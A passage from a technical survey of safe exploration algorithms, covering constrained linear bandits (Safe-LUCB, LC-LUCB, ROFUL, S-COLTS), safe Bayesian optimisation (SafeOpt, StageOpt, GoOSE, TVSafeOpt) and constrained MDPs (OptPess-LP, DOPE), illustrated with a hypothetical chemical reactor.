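| 0.5 | 0.05 | 1/9 | 21 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 1/5 | 3 |

Halving the margin from 0.1 to 0.05 nearly doubles the factor, while a baseline whose reward is already close to the best needs little extra optimism. A wrong α can reduce reward but cannot make the controller unsafe, because α affects only how the controller ranks actions that have already passed the cost test.

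In physical units, the second term of α is also multiplied by the ratio of the cost half-width to the reward half-width. For a reactor with a possible gain of 8 percentage points, a margin of 15 °C, and half-widths of 3 percentage points for reward and 9 °C for cost, α is 1 + 2 × (8/15) × (9/3), or 4.2.

### Safe-LUCB: exploring first

Before this repair existed, Amani and colleagues kept the ordinary bonus and relied on an initial exploration phase, in which their algorithm, Safe-LUCB, takes random actions known to be safe. In one of their simulated problems, regret grew much faster without this phase.

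The length of that phase depends on the slack s, the distance between the optimum's cost and the threshold. If s is positive and the learner knows it, a phase of length proportional to β²/s² is enough, so halving the slack makes the phase about four times as long. After the phase, x⋆ passes the test and the usual argument for optimism works. The phase grows only logarithmically with K, so total regret grows at about √K.

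If the optimum lies on the limit, no amount of exploration is enough to confirm that it is safe. Exploring for n trials adds regret proportional to n. The remaining uncertainty is proportional to 1/√n and reduces the reward in each later trial, which adds regret of about K/√n over K trials. The total is smallest when n is proportional to K^(2/3), and regret then grows at that rate too. For a million trials, ignoring constants and logarithms, K^(2/3) is 10,000, while √K is 1,000. The K^(2/3) rate also applies when the learner doesn't know the slack. A variant called GSLUCB estimates the slack during exploration and stops exploring early if it can. It did better in simulation, but Amani and colleagues give no separate regret bound for it.

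Safe-LUCB solves a harder problem in one respect, because it never measures the cost. It assumes instead that the same unknown parameters determine reward and cost through a known matrix. For example, a controller without a thermometer would have to infer a reactor's peak temperature from its yield. The later √K results assume a noisy measurement of the cost after every trial, so part of their advantage comes from better data. Pacchiano and colleagues note that their method applies to the Safe-LUCB problem only in special cases.

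### Optimistic-pessimistic linear bandits

*Stochastic Bandits with Linear Constraints* (Pacchiano, Bartlett and colleagues, 2020) introduced the larger reward bonus in an algorithm called OPLB, for optimistic-pessimistic linear bandit. Because r⋆ is unknown, OPLB replaces the possible gain with its maximum, 1, which gives a factor of 1 + 2/d. The 2024 version, LC-LUCB, uses the baseline's known reward to lower the factor to 1 + 2(1 − r₀)/d. In the example above, these factors are 21 and 15, compared with 11 if r⋆ were known.

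The two algorithms also apply the cost limit differently. OPLB chooses a probability distribution over actions and limits only its expected cost, so the mixture can be a random choice between the baseline and a new action that exceeds the limit. LC-LUCB limits the mean cost of every action it runs, so the mixture must itself be an action. The set of actions must therefore contain the whole line segment from x₀ to each of its members, a property called star-convexity. Jacket temperatures have this property, but a choice between two catalysts does not.

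For unrelated options such as catalysts, the 2020 paper presents a simpler algorithm, OPB, which limits expected cost. Before each trial, OPB solves a small linear program to find the best distribution over options, which never needs to include more than two. In simulations with four options, its regret rose as the threshold moved closer to the baseline's cost.

With several constraints, the smallest margin determines the bonus for all of them. If the reactor's temperature margin is 0.1 and its pressure margin is 0.02, on scales with equal uncertainty, a gain of 0.5 requires a factor of 51 instead of the 11 that the temperature margin alone would require. Choosing a baseline with a wider pressure margin would speed up learning, but widening the temperature margin would not change the factor.

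If LC-LUCB first has to estimate the baseline's reward and cost, the regret from that phase can grow in proportion to 1/d², so a baseline close to the limit delays exploration.

In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Linear Bandits with Safety Constraints*, Amani and Thrampoulidis (2020) study a network of learners in which each exchanges data only with its neighbours. The regret of their safe algorithm grows with the total number of trials at the same rate as it would without constraints. A company with several identical reactors could pool data from its batches this way.

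The pessimistic-optimistic algorithm in *An Efficient Pessimistic-Optimistic Algorithm for Stochastic Linear Bandits with General Constraints* (Liu, Shi and Li, 2021) has a similar name but a different guarantee. It ensures zero constraint violation only after an initial period.

### Directional optimism

A fixed bonus factor has to allow for the worst case from the start and stays the same after thousands of trials. Hutchinson, Turan and Alizadeh (2023), in *Directional Optimism for Safe Linear Bandits*, avoid it by splitting the choice into two steps. They treat the baseline as the origin, with zero reward and zero cost, so the margin d equals the threshold. Their algorithm, ROFUL, then works as follows:

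1. Form an optimistic set of all actions whose lower cost bound is within the threshold, and find the action x̃ in it with the highest upper bound on reward.
2. Move from x̃ back towards the baseline until the upper cost bound is within the threshold, and run the action at that point.

The optimistic set contains x⋆ whenever the bounds hold, so even with an ordinary bonus, x̃ has a score of at least r⋆. In the earlier example, x⋆ has a lower cost bound exactly at the threshold and an upper reward bound of at least 0.8, so it beats the third action. ROFUL then goes one-fifth of the way towards x⋆, which is the same action the controller chose with the enlarged bonus.

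Moving back also gives up some of the gain. By the same calculation as before, the fraction that remains is at least d/(d + 2βw(x̃)). The share lost is at most 2βw(xₖ)/d, where xₖ is the action that the controller runs. This bound still depends on 1/d, but it shrinks as data accumulate.

Hutchinson and colleagues compare ROFUL with a generic fixed-factor algorithm, GenOP. Let Sθ and Sₐ be the assumed upper limits on the sizes of the reward and cost parameter vectors, ‖θ‖ the true size of the reward vector, and d the threshold. Apart from a common term, the regret bounds are 2(‖θ‖ + Sₐ)/d for ROFUL and 2 + 2Sθ/d for GenOP. Suppose both limits are 1 and the true size is 0.5. When d is 0.8, these expressions equal 3.75 for ROFUL and 4.5 for GenOP. When d is 0.2, ROFUL has the larger value, 15 compared with 12 for GenOP.

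The simulations partly support this. Over 30 random problems with thresholds between 0.25 and 1, ROFUL had lower average regret than GenOP. With thresholds between 0.05 and 0.25, their averages were similar, but GenOP's results varied less. Directional optimism is therefore not clearly better for a plant that operates close to its limits.

The learner does better when one direction is clearly the best. If every safe action in another direction earns at least a known amount less than x⋆, the learner needs only a limited number of trials to identify the right direction. After that, it only has to learn how far to go, and the main part of the regret no longer depends on the number of features. Hutchinson and colleagues show that fixed-factor algorithms can benefit from this gap in reward too. They also give an elimination algorithm, Safe-PE, for a limited number of directions. Its regret bound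 grows more slowly with the number of features, at √(pK) instead of p√K, but ROFUL had lower regret in their simulation with ten directions.

*Online Learning with Unknown Constraints* (Sridharan and Yoo, 2024) extends the two-step idea beyond linear problems. One procedure proposes an action from the optimistic set, and a second moves it into the pessimistic set. The paper defines a measure that weighs the reward lost in this move against the information gained about the constraint, and proves that no safe algorithm can learn well in the long run where the measure stays large. For linear constraints, the method's regret grows as √K, compared with K^(2/3) for an earlier method that explored first. After each trial, the learner sees what every action would have earned, information that a reactor operator lacks.

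### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling replaces the bonus with randomness. Before each trial, the learner draws a random parameter vector from around its estimate and picks the action that would be best if the draw were correct. The learner still tries uncertain actions because some draws make them look best.

Moradipari, Amani and colleagues introduced a safe version, Safe-LTS, in 2019. It draws only the reward parameters at random and keeps the pessimistic cost test. The trap remains, so Safe-LTS widens the spread of its draws by a fixed factor, as Hutchinson and colleagues describe. It also requires a convex set of actions with the safe action at the origin. In Pacchiano and colleagues' simulations with 5 and 10 features, LC-LUCB had lower regret than Safe-LTS, but the results were averaged over only ten runs.

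Sampling is attractive because it needs less computation. Finding the exact optimistic-pessimistic choice can be intractable even when the set of actions is convex. According to *Constrained Linear Thompson Sampling* (Gangrade and Saligrama, 2025), practical approximations solve 2p optimisation problems with curved constraints before each trial, while Safe-LTS solves one. The approximations also raise the regret bound from p√K to p^(3/2)√K, the same as for Thompson sampling, so they largely lose the theoretical advantage of exact optimism.

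Gangrade and Saligrama's own algorithm, S-COLTS, draws both the reward and the constraint parameters at random, so the problem it has to solve has only linear constraints. Like ROFUL, it then moves the chosen action back towards the baseline until it passes the pessimistic test. The action first chosen from the random draws can be unsafe, but the controller does not run it.

If each constraint gets its own random draw, each draw has a separate chance to exclude x⋆. In simple experiments, useful exploratory choices became rarer as the number of constraints grew. S-COLTS therefore draws one random vector, adds it to the reward estimate and subtracts it from every cost estimate. A draw that raises an action's estimated reward also lowers its estimated costs. With at least a fixed probability, x⋆ then looks both safe and at least as good as it really is.

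S-COLTS must be given a safe action, but it doesn't need to know that action's reward or cost. It repeats the action until the lower confidence bound on its safety margin d is at least half the upper bound, which takes a number of trials proportional to 1/d². Its regret bound contains the factor 1 + (r⋆ − r₀)/d, although the algorithm uses no bonus factor. Gangrade and Saligrama report that this factor appears in every known regret bound for linear bandit methods that never violate their constraints. Lower bounds on regret show that some dependence on the margin is unavoidable.

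The table sets out the main differences, leaving out logarithms and constants.

| Algorithm | How it reaches x⋆ | What it must know | Growth of regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe-LUCB | Explores first | Size limit on the parameters, plus the slack for the faster rate | √K with known slack, otherwise K^(2/3) |
| LC-LUCB | Multiplies the reward bonus | Safe action, though it can estimate its reward and cost | (1 + (1 − r₀)/d) p√K |
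| ROFUL | Picks a direction optimistically, then moves back | Safe action with zero reward and cost | p√K/d |
| Safe-LTS | Widens its random reward draws | Safe action with zero cost | p^(3/2)√K/d |
| S-COLTS | Draws reward and cost together, then moves back | Safe action | (1 + (r⋆ − r₀)/d) p^(3/2)√K |

Other recent papers change the problem. *The Safety-Privacy Tradeoff in Linear Bandits* (2025) considers several learners that share one safety constraint and add noise to their data before sending it to a coordinator they do not trust. Its regret bound shows how each learner's level of privacy affects the group. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025) starts from a linear bandit with a limit on expected cost and a strictly safe policy, then extends the method to sequences of decisions. *Safety by Design* (2026) studies limits on the realised cost of each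 action.

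## How does the set of permitted settings grow when the response is nonlinear?

In a linear problem, reward and cost change at a constant rate along the line from the baseline to the optimum, so a large enough reward bonus keeps the controller moving towards the optimum. In a nonlinear process, the yield may fall before it rises, and the peak temperature may climb slowly in one range and steeply in the next. The controller then needs some trials mainly to show that further settings are safe, even if they bring little reward.

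SafeOpt, which Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, plans such trials. The original version requires that the reward itself never fall below a minimum. Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016) extended it to any number of constraints separate from the reward in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*. The rules below follow their version, with the signs reversed for an upper limit.

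### The SafeOpt algorithm

SafeOpt works on a finite grid of settings and uses Gaussian process bounds f⁻ and f⁺ on the reward and g⁻ and g⁺ on the cost. It also needs a slope limit L, called a Lipschitz constant, such that the costs of any two settings x and x′ differ by at most L|x − x′|. Before trial n, the algorithm takes four steps.

1. **Safe set.** Sₙ contains every setting x′ for which some x in the previous safe set satisfies g⁺(x) + L|x − x′| ≤ τ.
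2. **Potential maximisers.** Mₙ contains every x in Sₙ whose upper reward bound f⁺(x) is at least as high as the best lower reward bound in Sₙ.
3. **Potential expanders.** Gₙ contains every x in Sₙ for which some x′ outside Sₙ satisfies g⁻(x) + L|x − x′| ≤ τ.
4. **Choice.** The controller runs the setting in Mₙ or Gₙ with the widest confidence interval, whether for reward or for cost.

The safe-set test is pessimistic, while the expander test optimistically estimates how far the safe set could grow if the cost were at its lower bound.

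Suppose a reactor has a milder reaction than the one in the running example but the same 180 °C limit. At a set-point of 140 °C, the upper bound on the peak is 172 °C, and the peak rises by at most 2 °C for each degree of set-point. The remaining 8 °C allows the set-point to rise by 8/2 = 4 °C, so every set-point up to 144 °C is permitted without being tried. If the lower bound on the peak at 140 °C is 168 °C, better data could lower the upper bound enough to permit set-points up to 146 °C, which makes 140 °C an expander.

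Suppose further batches narrow the bounds on the peak at 140 °C to 169–170 °C. The safe set then extends to 145 °C. On a grid of whole degrees, 140 °C is no longer an expander, because even a peak of 169 °C would not be low enough to permit 146 °C. The controller has to run hotter settings to go further, and its steps shorten as the peak nears the limit. From a setting with an upper bound of 179 °C, the slope limit allows an increase of only half a degree.

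SafeOpt intersects each new confidence interval with the previous one, so its bounds only tighten and the safe set never shrinks. With several constraints, a setting must pass all of them. If set-points up to 144 °C pass the temperature test but only those up to 142 °C pass the pressure test, the safe set ends at 142 °C.

The slope limit is often hard to estimate. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause, 2015), which Stenger and colleagues credit with bringing safe Bayesian optimisation to control and robotics, drops it. The method permits a setting when the Gaussian process bound there is within the safety limit. To test whether a setting is an expander, it adds an imaginary noise-free reading there, equal to the optimistic bound, and checks whether the model would then permit any new setting. Without the slope limit, safety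 depends entirely on the Gaussian process bounds, whereas a slope limit derived from physics can offer some protection when those bounds are wrong.

### Why optimism inside the safe set can stall

The basic optimistic-pessimistic rule could use the same safe set without deliberately expanding it. Suppose a reactor's yield is 74% at 124 °C, falls to 70% at 130 °C and rises to 82% at 138 °C, and the safe set ends at 130 °C. Once the data show that the yield at 130 °C is at most 72%, the optimistic controller stops running the reactor at that temperature. The peak bounds at 130 °C stay wide, so the safe set doesn't grow and the controller never reaches 138 °C.

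SafeOpt keeps 130 °C as an expander despite its low yield. If new batches there lower the upper bound on the peak temperature to 172 °C, a slope limit of 2 °C per degree extends the safe set to 134 °C, and the controller can continue from there.

A fixed reward bonus does not protect against this trap in general, because reward is lower at the edge of the safe set than in its interior and the bonus shrinks as data accumulate. But in the original running example, yield and peak both rise with the set-point, so the highest yield bound tends to lie at the edge of the safe set, and optimism expands the set without a separate rule.

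Sui, Gotovos and colleagues tested this rule under the name Safe-UCB. They drew 100 random functions and ran 100 trials from each of 100 safe starting points per function. SafeOpt found better settings on average, because Safe-UCB sometimes failed to try low-reward settings at the edge of the permitted set. The two methods performed much more similarly on film ratings and on data from spinal stimulation in rats, so the benefit of deliberate expansion depends on the shape of the response.

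### The best safe setting may be out of reach

Even perfect expansion of the permitted set can't cross a gap of unsafe settings. In a hypothetical semi-batch reactor, operators add one ingredient gradually. Little of it reacts when the jacket is cool, and it reacts as fast as it arrives when the jacket is hot. Temperatures in between are unsafe because unreacted material builds up and then reacts all at once.

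| Jacket set-point | True mean peak | Best yield in the range |
|---|---|---|
| 100–115 °C | Below 180 °C | 62% |
| 116–139 °C | Above 180 °C, up to 240 °C | Not permitted |
| 140–150 °C | Below 180 °C | 85% |

The best safe setting yields 85%, but a controller that starts at 100 °C can reach only 62%. Any intermediate trial would break the limit, and the slope limit is not enough to show that a jump of 25 degrees is safe from a setting already close to 180 °C. Dropping the slope limit rarely helps, because a Gaussian process with a typical kernel can confirm only settings near past trials. If operators already know a safe setting in the hot range, they can include it in the starting set.

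To define what is reachable, suppose the controller can learn the cost of every setting in a set S to within an error ε. It can then add every x for which some x′ in S satisfies

g(x′) + ε + L|x − x′| ≤ τ.

Repeating this step until no more settings qualify gives the reachable set, and the highest reward in that set is the reachable optimum. A loose slope limit makes the reachable set smaller even where there is no gap. On a grid of whole degrees with L = 2 °C per degree, a setting whose true peak is 178.5 °C can never be used to admit its hotter neighbour, even if the neighbour's peak is only 179.5 °C.

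### What SafeOpt guarantees

With probability at least 1 − δ, every setting that SafeOpt runs is safe, and the algorithm eventually identifies a setting whose reward is within ε of the reachable optimum. Its recommendation is the setting in the safe set with the highest lower reward bound. In the notation used for the confidence sets, the theorem of Sui, Gotovos and colleagues says that this takes at most n trials, where n is the smallest number that satisfies

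n / (β²γₙ) ≥ 4(N + 1) / (ε² ln(1 + 1/η²)).

- N is the number of settings the controller could reach with error-free measurements.
- β is the width multiplier, and γₙ measures the most that n trials can reveal.
- η is the standard deviation of the noise. Both η and ε are fractions of the Gaussian process's prior standard deviation.

The proof divides the run into stages during which the safe set stays the same. Within a stage, the widest interval among the maximisers and expanders keeps shrinking. Once its width is below ε, the safe set either grows or already contains everything reachable. The safe set can grow at most N times, which is why N appears in the bound.

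The theorem proves that the search doesn't stall permanently, but its bound is far too loose for planning how many batches a plant will need. With N = 25, β = 7.4, η = 0.2 and ε = 0.1, and even with γₙ held at 10 when it would really grow with n, the formula requires about 1.7 million trials, whereas the simulations above used 100.

The theorem also requires a safe start, a correct norm limit B, a correct slope limit, a finite grid and a plant that does not change. The original version assumes bounded noise, which Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig relaxed to sub-Gaussian noise. Neither version limits total regret. Expanding the permitted set can require many batches at poor settings, so SafeOpt can lose a lot of yield before it finds an excellent final setting.

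### Spending fewer trials on expansion

SafeOpt's choice rule directly compares the widths of intervals for different quantities. A yield interval of 4 percentage points counts as wider than a temperature interval of 3 °C, and a change of units could reverse the order. StageOpt, from *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Zhuang and colleagues, 2018), avoids comparing reward intervals with cost intervals. It first runs only expanders, picking the one with the widest cost interval. When the safe set is large enough, it switches to running the permitted setting with the highest upper reward bound.

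In simulations on a grid of 625 settings, StageOpt expanded the safe set at least as fast as SafeOpt and found a good setting sooner, though the two were similar in the simplest test. Sui, Zhuang and colleagues also used StageOpt to choose spinal stimulation patterns for a patient with tetraplegia, in 564 trials over ten weeks. It tried no unsafe patterns and eventually found some that were better than the physicians' best choice, but the physicians were confident that it had covered the whole safe region only after 300 to 400 trials. A reactor that runs two batches a day would need at least 150 days to complete that many trials.

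Much of this effort can be unnecessary. If the best yield lies at 124 °C and the data already rule out a better one at hotter settings, mapping the exact edge of the safe set wastes batches. *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2019) addresses this with an algorithm called GoOSE (goal-oriented safe exploration). An ordinary optimiser proposes a setting from an optimistic safe set, which contains every setting that might still prove reachable. GoOSE runs the proposed setting if it is in the pessimistic safe set. Otherwise, it runs permitted settings that could help confirm the proposal, until it can admit the proposal or rule it out.

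For example, if the optimiser proposes 138 °C and the safe set ends at 130 °C, GoOSE runs batches near the hot edge. It runs none to find the cold edge if the optimiser never proposes a setting below 110 °C. In the worst case, it needs as many safety trials as a method that explores everything. In simulations, it converged faster than SafeOpt and StageOpt. Its advantage was larger with two inputs than with one, because a two-dimensional safe set has more edge that doesn't need exploring. These tests used the same function as both reward and constraint, so they don't show how many trials GoOSE saves when yield and temperature behave differently.

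Testing the setting with the widest interval also does not always teach the controller the most. A setting's bounds may be wide because its thermometer readings are noisy, and then another batch there reveals little. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Bottero, Luis and colleagues, 2024) therefore selects trials by information gain. Its algorithm, ISE-BO, looks for the setting inside the safe set where a reading would reveal most about whether a setting elsewhere is safe. A second criterion measures how much a reading would reveal about the highest achievable reward.

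ISE-BO needs neither a slope limit nor a grid. Bottero and colleagues report that it learned from fewer trials than existing methods. They also describe a more general method, developed independently in *Transductive Active Learning* (2024), which selects permitted trials for the information they give about any given set of targets. When the targets are the settings that might be optimal, this method performs safe optimisation.

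### When one variable always makes the process riskier

Extra structure in the constraint can solve both the regret problem and the problem of separated regions. Suppose the controller of the semi-batch reactor can also choose the feed rate. With no feed, nothing reacts, so every jacket temperature is safe. At each temperature, a faster feed raises the peak. The controller can therefore start at 145 °C with no feed and then raise the rate, without running a dangerous batch at 130 °C.

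Losalka and Scarlett (2024) use this structure in *No-Regret Algorithms for Safe Bayesian Optimization with Monotonicity Constraints*. Their algorithm, M-SafeOpt, requires a variable s such that increasing s always raises the cost and setting s to zero is safe whatever the other inputs are. It can then search for the best safe setting overall. Its average regret per trial also shrinks towards zero, which SafeOpt does not guarantee.

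To limit regret, M-SafeOpt expands the permitted set only where a better setting might lie outside it, and it discards inputs that cannot be optimal. This requires an upper limit on how fast the reward can rise with s and a lower limit on how fast the constrained quantity must rise. Suppose the highest permitted feed rate at a jacket temperature of 130 °C is 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the peak temperature at that rate is known to be at least 172 °C. If the peak rises by at least 40 °C per unit of feed, no rate above 0.7 can be safe. If yield rises by at most 30 percentage points per unit, going from 0.5 to 0.7 adds at most 6 points. With an upper bound of 60% on yield across the permitted feed rates, no safe rate at 130 °C can yield more than 66%. The controller can drop 130 °C once another temperature is certain to yield more than that.

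Losalka and Scarlett argue that growth limits of this kind are unavoidable in general. They also show that a simpler algorithm is enough when reward and cost both rise with s. The hardest condition to meet may be that setting s to zero must be safe for every combination of the other inputs. For instance, stopping the feed to a reactor that already holds all its ingredients does not stop the reaction.

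### Plants that change over time

SafeOpt treats a setting as permanently safe once it has admitted it. That is dangerous if deposits build up on the cooling surface and the same set-point produces a hotter peak each month. TVSafeOpt, which Li, Zagorowska and colleagues (2024) present in *Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel*, allows the safe set to shrink. It needs a limit D on how much the cost can change between trials, and it admits x′ only if

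g⁺(x) + L|x − x′| + D ≤ τ.

The algorithm also widens each old interval by D on both sides before combining it with new data. Suppose D is 0.5 °C per batch in the milder reactor. With an upper bound of 172 °C at the 140 °C setting, the algorithm now permits set-points up to 143.75 °C instead of 144 °C. After ten batches without useful new data, that bound could rise to 177 °C, and the largest permitted increase from 140 °C would shrink to 1.25 °C. If no setting passes the test, the algorithm stops, so a plant needs a separate shutdown or fallback procedure.

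TVSafeOpt's safety guarantee holds while the plant is changing, but its guarantee of a near-optimal setting applies only after the plant stops changing. Even then, the guarantee covers only a comparison with settings that can be reached while keeping an extra margin equal to the total drift. If the peak temperature could have drifted by 5 °C in total, the comparison excludes settings that can be reached only by going within 5 °C of the limit.

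Li and colleagues simulated three gas compressors with wear and changing demand. TVSafeOpt's safe sets contained 73.9% fewer violations than SafeOpt's but covered 40.0% less of the truly safe region, and its total regret was 74.9% higher. Its safe sets still included some unsafe settings. The theorem would rule these out with high probability, but it requires slope and drift limits that the practical version used in the experiments left out. In a simpler simulated problem, TVSafeOpt had 77.3% less regret than SafeOpt, so allowing for drift does not always reduce performance.

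The table compares how the algorithms choose trials and what they need in addition to a safe start and a norm limit.

| Algorithm | Next trial | Further requirements |
|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt | The most uncertain maximiser or expander | Slope limit, grid |
| StageOpt | Expanders first, then the highest upper reward bound | Slope limit, grid |
| GoOSE | The optimiser's proposal, or a permitted setting that helps to check it | Slope limit, grid, an optimiser |
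| ISE-BO | The setting most informative about safety or the optimum | None |
| M-SafeOpt | A promising setting, or an edge with possible gains beyond it | A variable that always raises cost and is safe at zero, growth limits |
| TVSafeOpt | As SafeOpt, within a set that can shrink | Slope and drift limits, grid |

### The difficulty with many inputs

A grid with 25 values per input has 625 settings for two inputs, 15,625 for three and about 244 million for six. SafeOpt must classify these settings before every trial, and the number of trials in its guarantee grows with the number of settings it can reach. The boundary of the safe set also grows. If the safe set fills the whole grid, 96 settings lie on its boundary with two inputs and 3,458 with three.

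A coarser grid saves computation but makes the permitted set harder to expand. With a slope limit of 2 °C per degree and grid points 5 degrees apart, the controller can move one step hotter only if the upper bound at its current setting is at most 170 °C, which is 10 °C below the limit. With a one-degree grid, it could move hotter with an upper bound of up to 178 °C.

Bottero and colleagues describe two earlier methods that reduce the computation. LineBO (Kirschner and colleagues, 2019) searches a few dimensions at a time, and a 2017 method by Duivenvoorden and colleagues approximates SafeOpt on continuous ranges but does not guarantee full exploration. ISE-BO also avoids the grid, but it must search over pairs of settings before each trial. All of these methods still need data in each new direction, so engineers can save more batches by choosing a few influential inputs before the search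 begins.

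## How does the method work when actions have delayed effects?

A controller that resets the jacket temperature every hour must predict each action's later effects as well as its immediate ones. In a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), these predictions depend on transition probabilities, which the controller also has to learn from data.

An error in an estimated transition probability causes an error in the predicted future cost. Suppose a batch lasts 24 hours and the cost is the number of hours above 170 °C, when a by-product forms. Heating now leads either to a mild state, followed by one hot hour on average, or to a reactive state, followed by six. If the data place the probability of the reactive state between 0.1 and 0.3, the expected number of hot hours lies between 1.5 and 2.5. This one-hour uncertainty remains even if the temperature of every state is known exactly.

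### OptPess-LP

OptPess-LP, the algorithm of Liu and colleagues, handles this by adding the transition error to the cost of each action. Before each episode, it computes the average reward r̂, the average cost ĉ and the frequency P̂ of every next state, separately for each combination of state, action and step. All three estimates share one half-width,

w = √(Z/N), with Z = ln(16S²AHK/δ),

where N is the number of earlier visits to that combination. The algorithm then replaces the estimated cost and reward with

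c⁺ = ĉ + (1 + SH)w and r⁺ = r̂ + (1 + 4H/d)(1 + SH)w.

In the cost penalty, the 1 covers the error in the estimated cost, and SH covers the error in the transition probabilities. Each of the S next-state probabilities can be wrong by up to w, and arriving in a different state changes the future cost by at most H, because each step costs at most 1. As long as the bounds hold, a policy's total c⁺ in the estimated model is at least its true expected cost, so the controller can plan as if P̂ were exact.

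The factor 1 + 4H/d in the reward bonus has the same purpose as the enlarged bonus in linear bandits. It is the earlier factor, 1 + 2(r⋆ − r₀)/d, with the possible gain r⋆ − r₀ replaced by its maximum, H, and the margin d replaced by d/2.

To find the best policy, the controller solves a linear program, which is where the LP in the name comes from. Its unknowns are the probabilities qₕ(s, a) of being in state s and taking action a at step h. The program maximises the sum of qₕ(s, a)r⁺ over all states, actions and steps, while the corresponding sum with c⁺ must not exceed τ. Further constraints make the probabilities consistent from one step to the next:

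Σₐ qₕ₊₁(s′, a) = Σₛ,ₐ P̂ₕ(s′ | s, a) qₕ(s, a).

The solution gives the policy, which at step h takes action a in state s with probability qₕ(s, a) divided by the sum of qₕ(s, ·) over all actions. For a reactor with 20 states, 5 actions and 24 steps, the program has 2,400 unknowns.

Planning over policies also removes LC-LUCB's requirement that every point between the baseline and the optimum be an available action. In a CMDP, the controller could choose at random between the baseline and the optimal policy before each episode, and Liu and colleagues show that a single policy achieves the same reward as this mixture. The guarantee therefore covers only the expected total cost of an episode.

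In early episodes, the penalties are so large that even the baseline fails the test. OptPess-LP runs the baseline anyway, because it is known to be safe, until the baseline's pessimistic cost falls below τ − d/2. Policies close to the baseline then pass too. This leaves half of the margin for exploration, so the bonus contains d/2 rather than d.

Liu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every episode respects the limit and regret grows at the rate

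(H³/d) √(S³AK),

apart from logarithms and a term that does not grow with K. The estimated model need not become accurate everywhere. It only has to predict the results of the policies that the controller actually runs, and each run supplies data about exactly those policies.

The number of baseline episodes is at most on the order of H⁴S³A divided by the smaller of d and d². Dividing the temperature range twice as finely doubles S and makes this bound eight times as large. A small margin also makes the bound large, and Zuo and Stradi's method, MA-OPS, safely searches for a baseline with a larger margin. For learners with no known safe policy, Liu and colleagues provide OptPess-PrimalDual, which allows some early violations.

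### How large is the cost penalty?

Take the same reactor, with 10,000 batches and δ = 0.01. Then Z is 27.4 and 1 + SH is 481, so the cost penalty is

481 √(27.4/N).

Bringing this penalty below 0.1 for a single state-action pair takes about 630 million visits. The controller can visit a pair at a given step only once per batch, so N never exceeds 10,000. Even at 10,000 visits the penalty is 25, which is more than the 24 hot hours possible in a batch. Since every step adds at least 25, every policy has a pessimistic total cost of at least 600. The controller therefore runs the baseline in all 10,000 batches. At one batch a day, it runs for 27 years without violating the constraint or improving on the baseline.

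With a limit of 12 expected hot hours and a baseline that averages 2.4, the margin is 9.6. The penalties along the baseline must total less than 4.8, or 0.2 per step. Getting them that low takes more than 150 million batches, even if the baseline passes through the same states every time.

Almost all of the penalty comes from uncertainty about the transition probabilities. If the controller knew them and had to learn only the costs, the factor of 481 would fall to 1, and about 2,700 visits would bring the penalty below 0.1. Reliable prior knowledge of how the reactor moves between states could therefore save far more batches than more accurate cost measurements.

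### DOPE: optimism about the transitions

DOPE, the algorithm of Bura and colleagues, is optimistic about the transitions as well as the reward. Before each episode, it jointly chooses a policy and a transition model from the confidence set to maximize the estimated reward while keeping the pessimistic cost within the limit.

In the earlier example, the data are consistent with a probability of 0.1 to 0.3 for the reactive state. OptPess-LP would plan with the estimated probability, perhaps 0.2. DOPE can plan with 0.1, which makes heating more likely to pass the cost test.

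It might seem unsafe to judge the cost with a favourable model, but the cost penalty makes up for it. DOPE uses

c⁺ = ĉ + w_c + H Σ w_P,

where w_c is the half-width for the cost and the sum runs over the half-widths w_P for all possible next states. Let ε be the expected total of the last term over an episode in the chosen model. Safety then follows in three steps:

1. The policy passes the test, so its estimated cost, its cost uncertainty and ε together come to at most τ.
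2. With the true costs but the chosen transitions, the total is therefore at most τ − ε.
3. Changing from the chosen transitions to the real ones adds at most ε, so the true total is at most τ.

For example, a policy with an estimated 8 hot hours, a cost uncertainty of 1 and a transition penalty of 3 exactly meets a limit of 12. In the chosen model it has at most 9 hot hours. The real reactor may enter hot states more often than the model predicts, but this adds at most 3 hours.

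The last step holds because the chosen and real probabilities both lie within w_P of the estimate, so they differ by at most 2w_P. Both sets of probabilities sum to 1, so any increase for one next state must come from decreases for others. This halves the largest possible effect on future cost, to H Σ w_P.

DOPE runs the baseline for a fixed number of episodes, on the order of S²AH⁴/d², and then switches to its own policies. Bura and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − 5δ, every episode is safe and regret grows as (H³S/d)√(AK). This regret bound is smaller than the OptPess-LP bound by a factor of √S, which is about 4.5 with 20 states.

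DOPE also has narrower transition bounds because it uses the empirical Bernstein inequality. The table shows the results of both sets of formulas for the reactor. The DOPE results are for the case where the action leads to either of two next states with equal probability.

| Quantity | OptPess-LP | DOPE |
|---|---|---|
| Cost penalty after 10,000 visits | 25 | 7.3 |
| Visits needed for a penalty below 0.1 | 630 million | 6.4 million |
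| Unknowns in the linear program | 2,400 | 48,000 |

The program is larger because it also chooses a model, so its unknowns must specify the next state too. DOPE needs about a hundred times fewer visits, but 10,000 batches are still far too few. With a margin of 9.6, its baseline phase would last 7.2 million batches, ignoring constants and logarithms.

### DOPE in simulation

Liu and colleagues gave no experimental results for OptPess-LP, so Bura and colleagues implemented it and compared it with DOPE on small problems, averaging 20 runs of each algorithm. Both algorithms started from the same kind of baseline, which used only 20% of the permitted cost.

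One problem has three states arranged in a ring. At each of six steps, the agent either moves to the next state or stays. Staying has a constraint cost of 1, and the expected total may not exceed 3. In the other problem, a wireless station streams media to a device. A fast service delivers a packet with probability 0.9 per step and a slow one with probability 0.1. The station tries to keep the device's 20-packet buffer from running empty, but may use the fast service in at most 5 of 10 steps on average.

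Neither DOPE nor OptPess-LP violated the constraint in either problem. OptCMDP, which is optimistic without being pessimistic, violated it heavily in both. OptPess-LP stayed on the baseline for long periods, so its regret kept growing in proportion to the number of episodes. DOPE also started on the baseline but left it much sooner, and its regret then grew roughly with the square root of the number of episodes. Less cautious baselines reduced DOPE's regret only a little.

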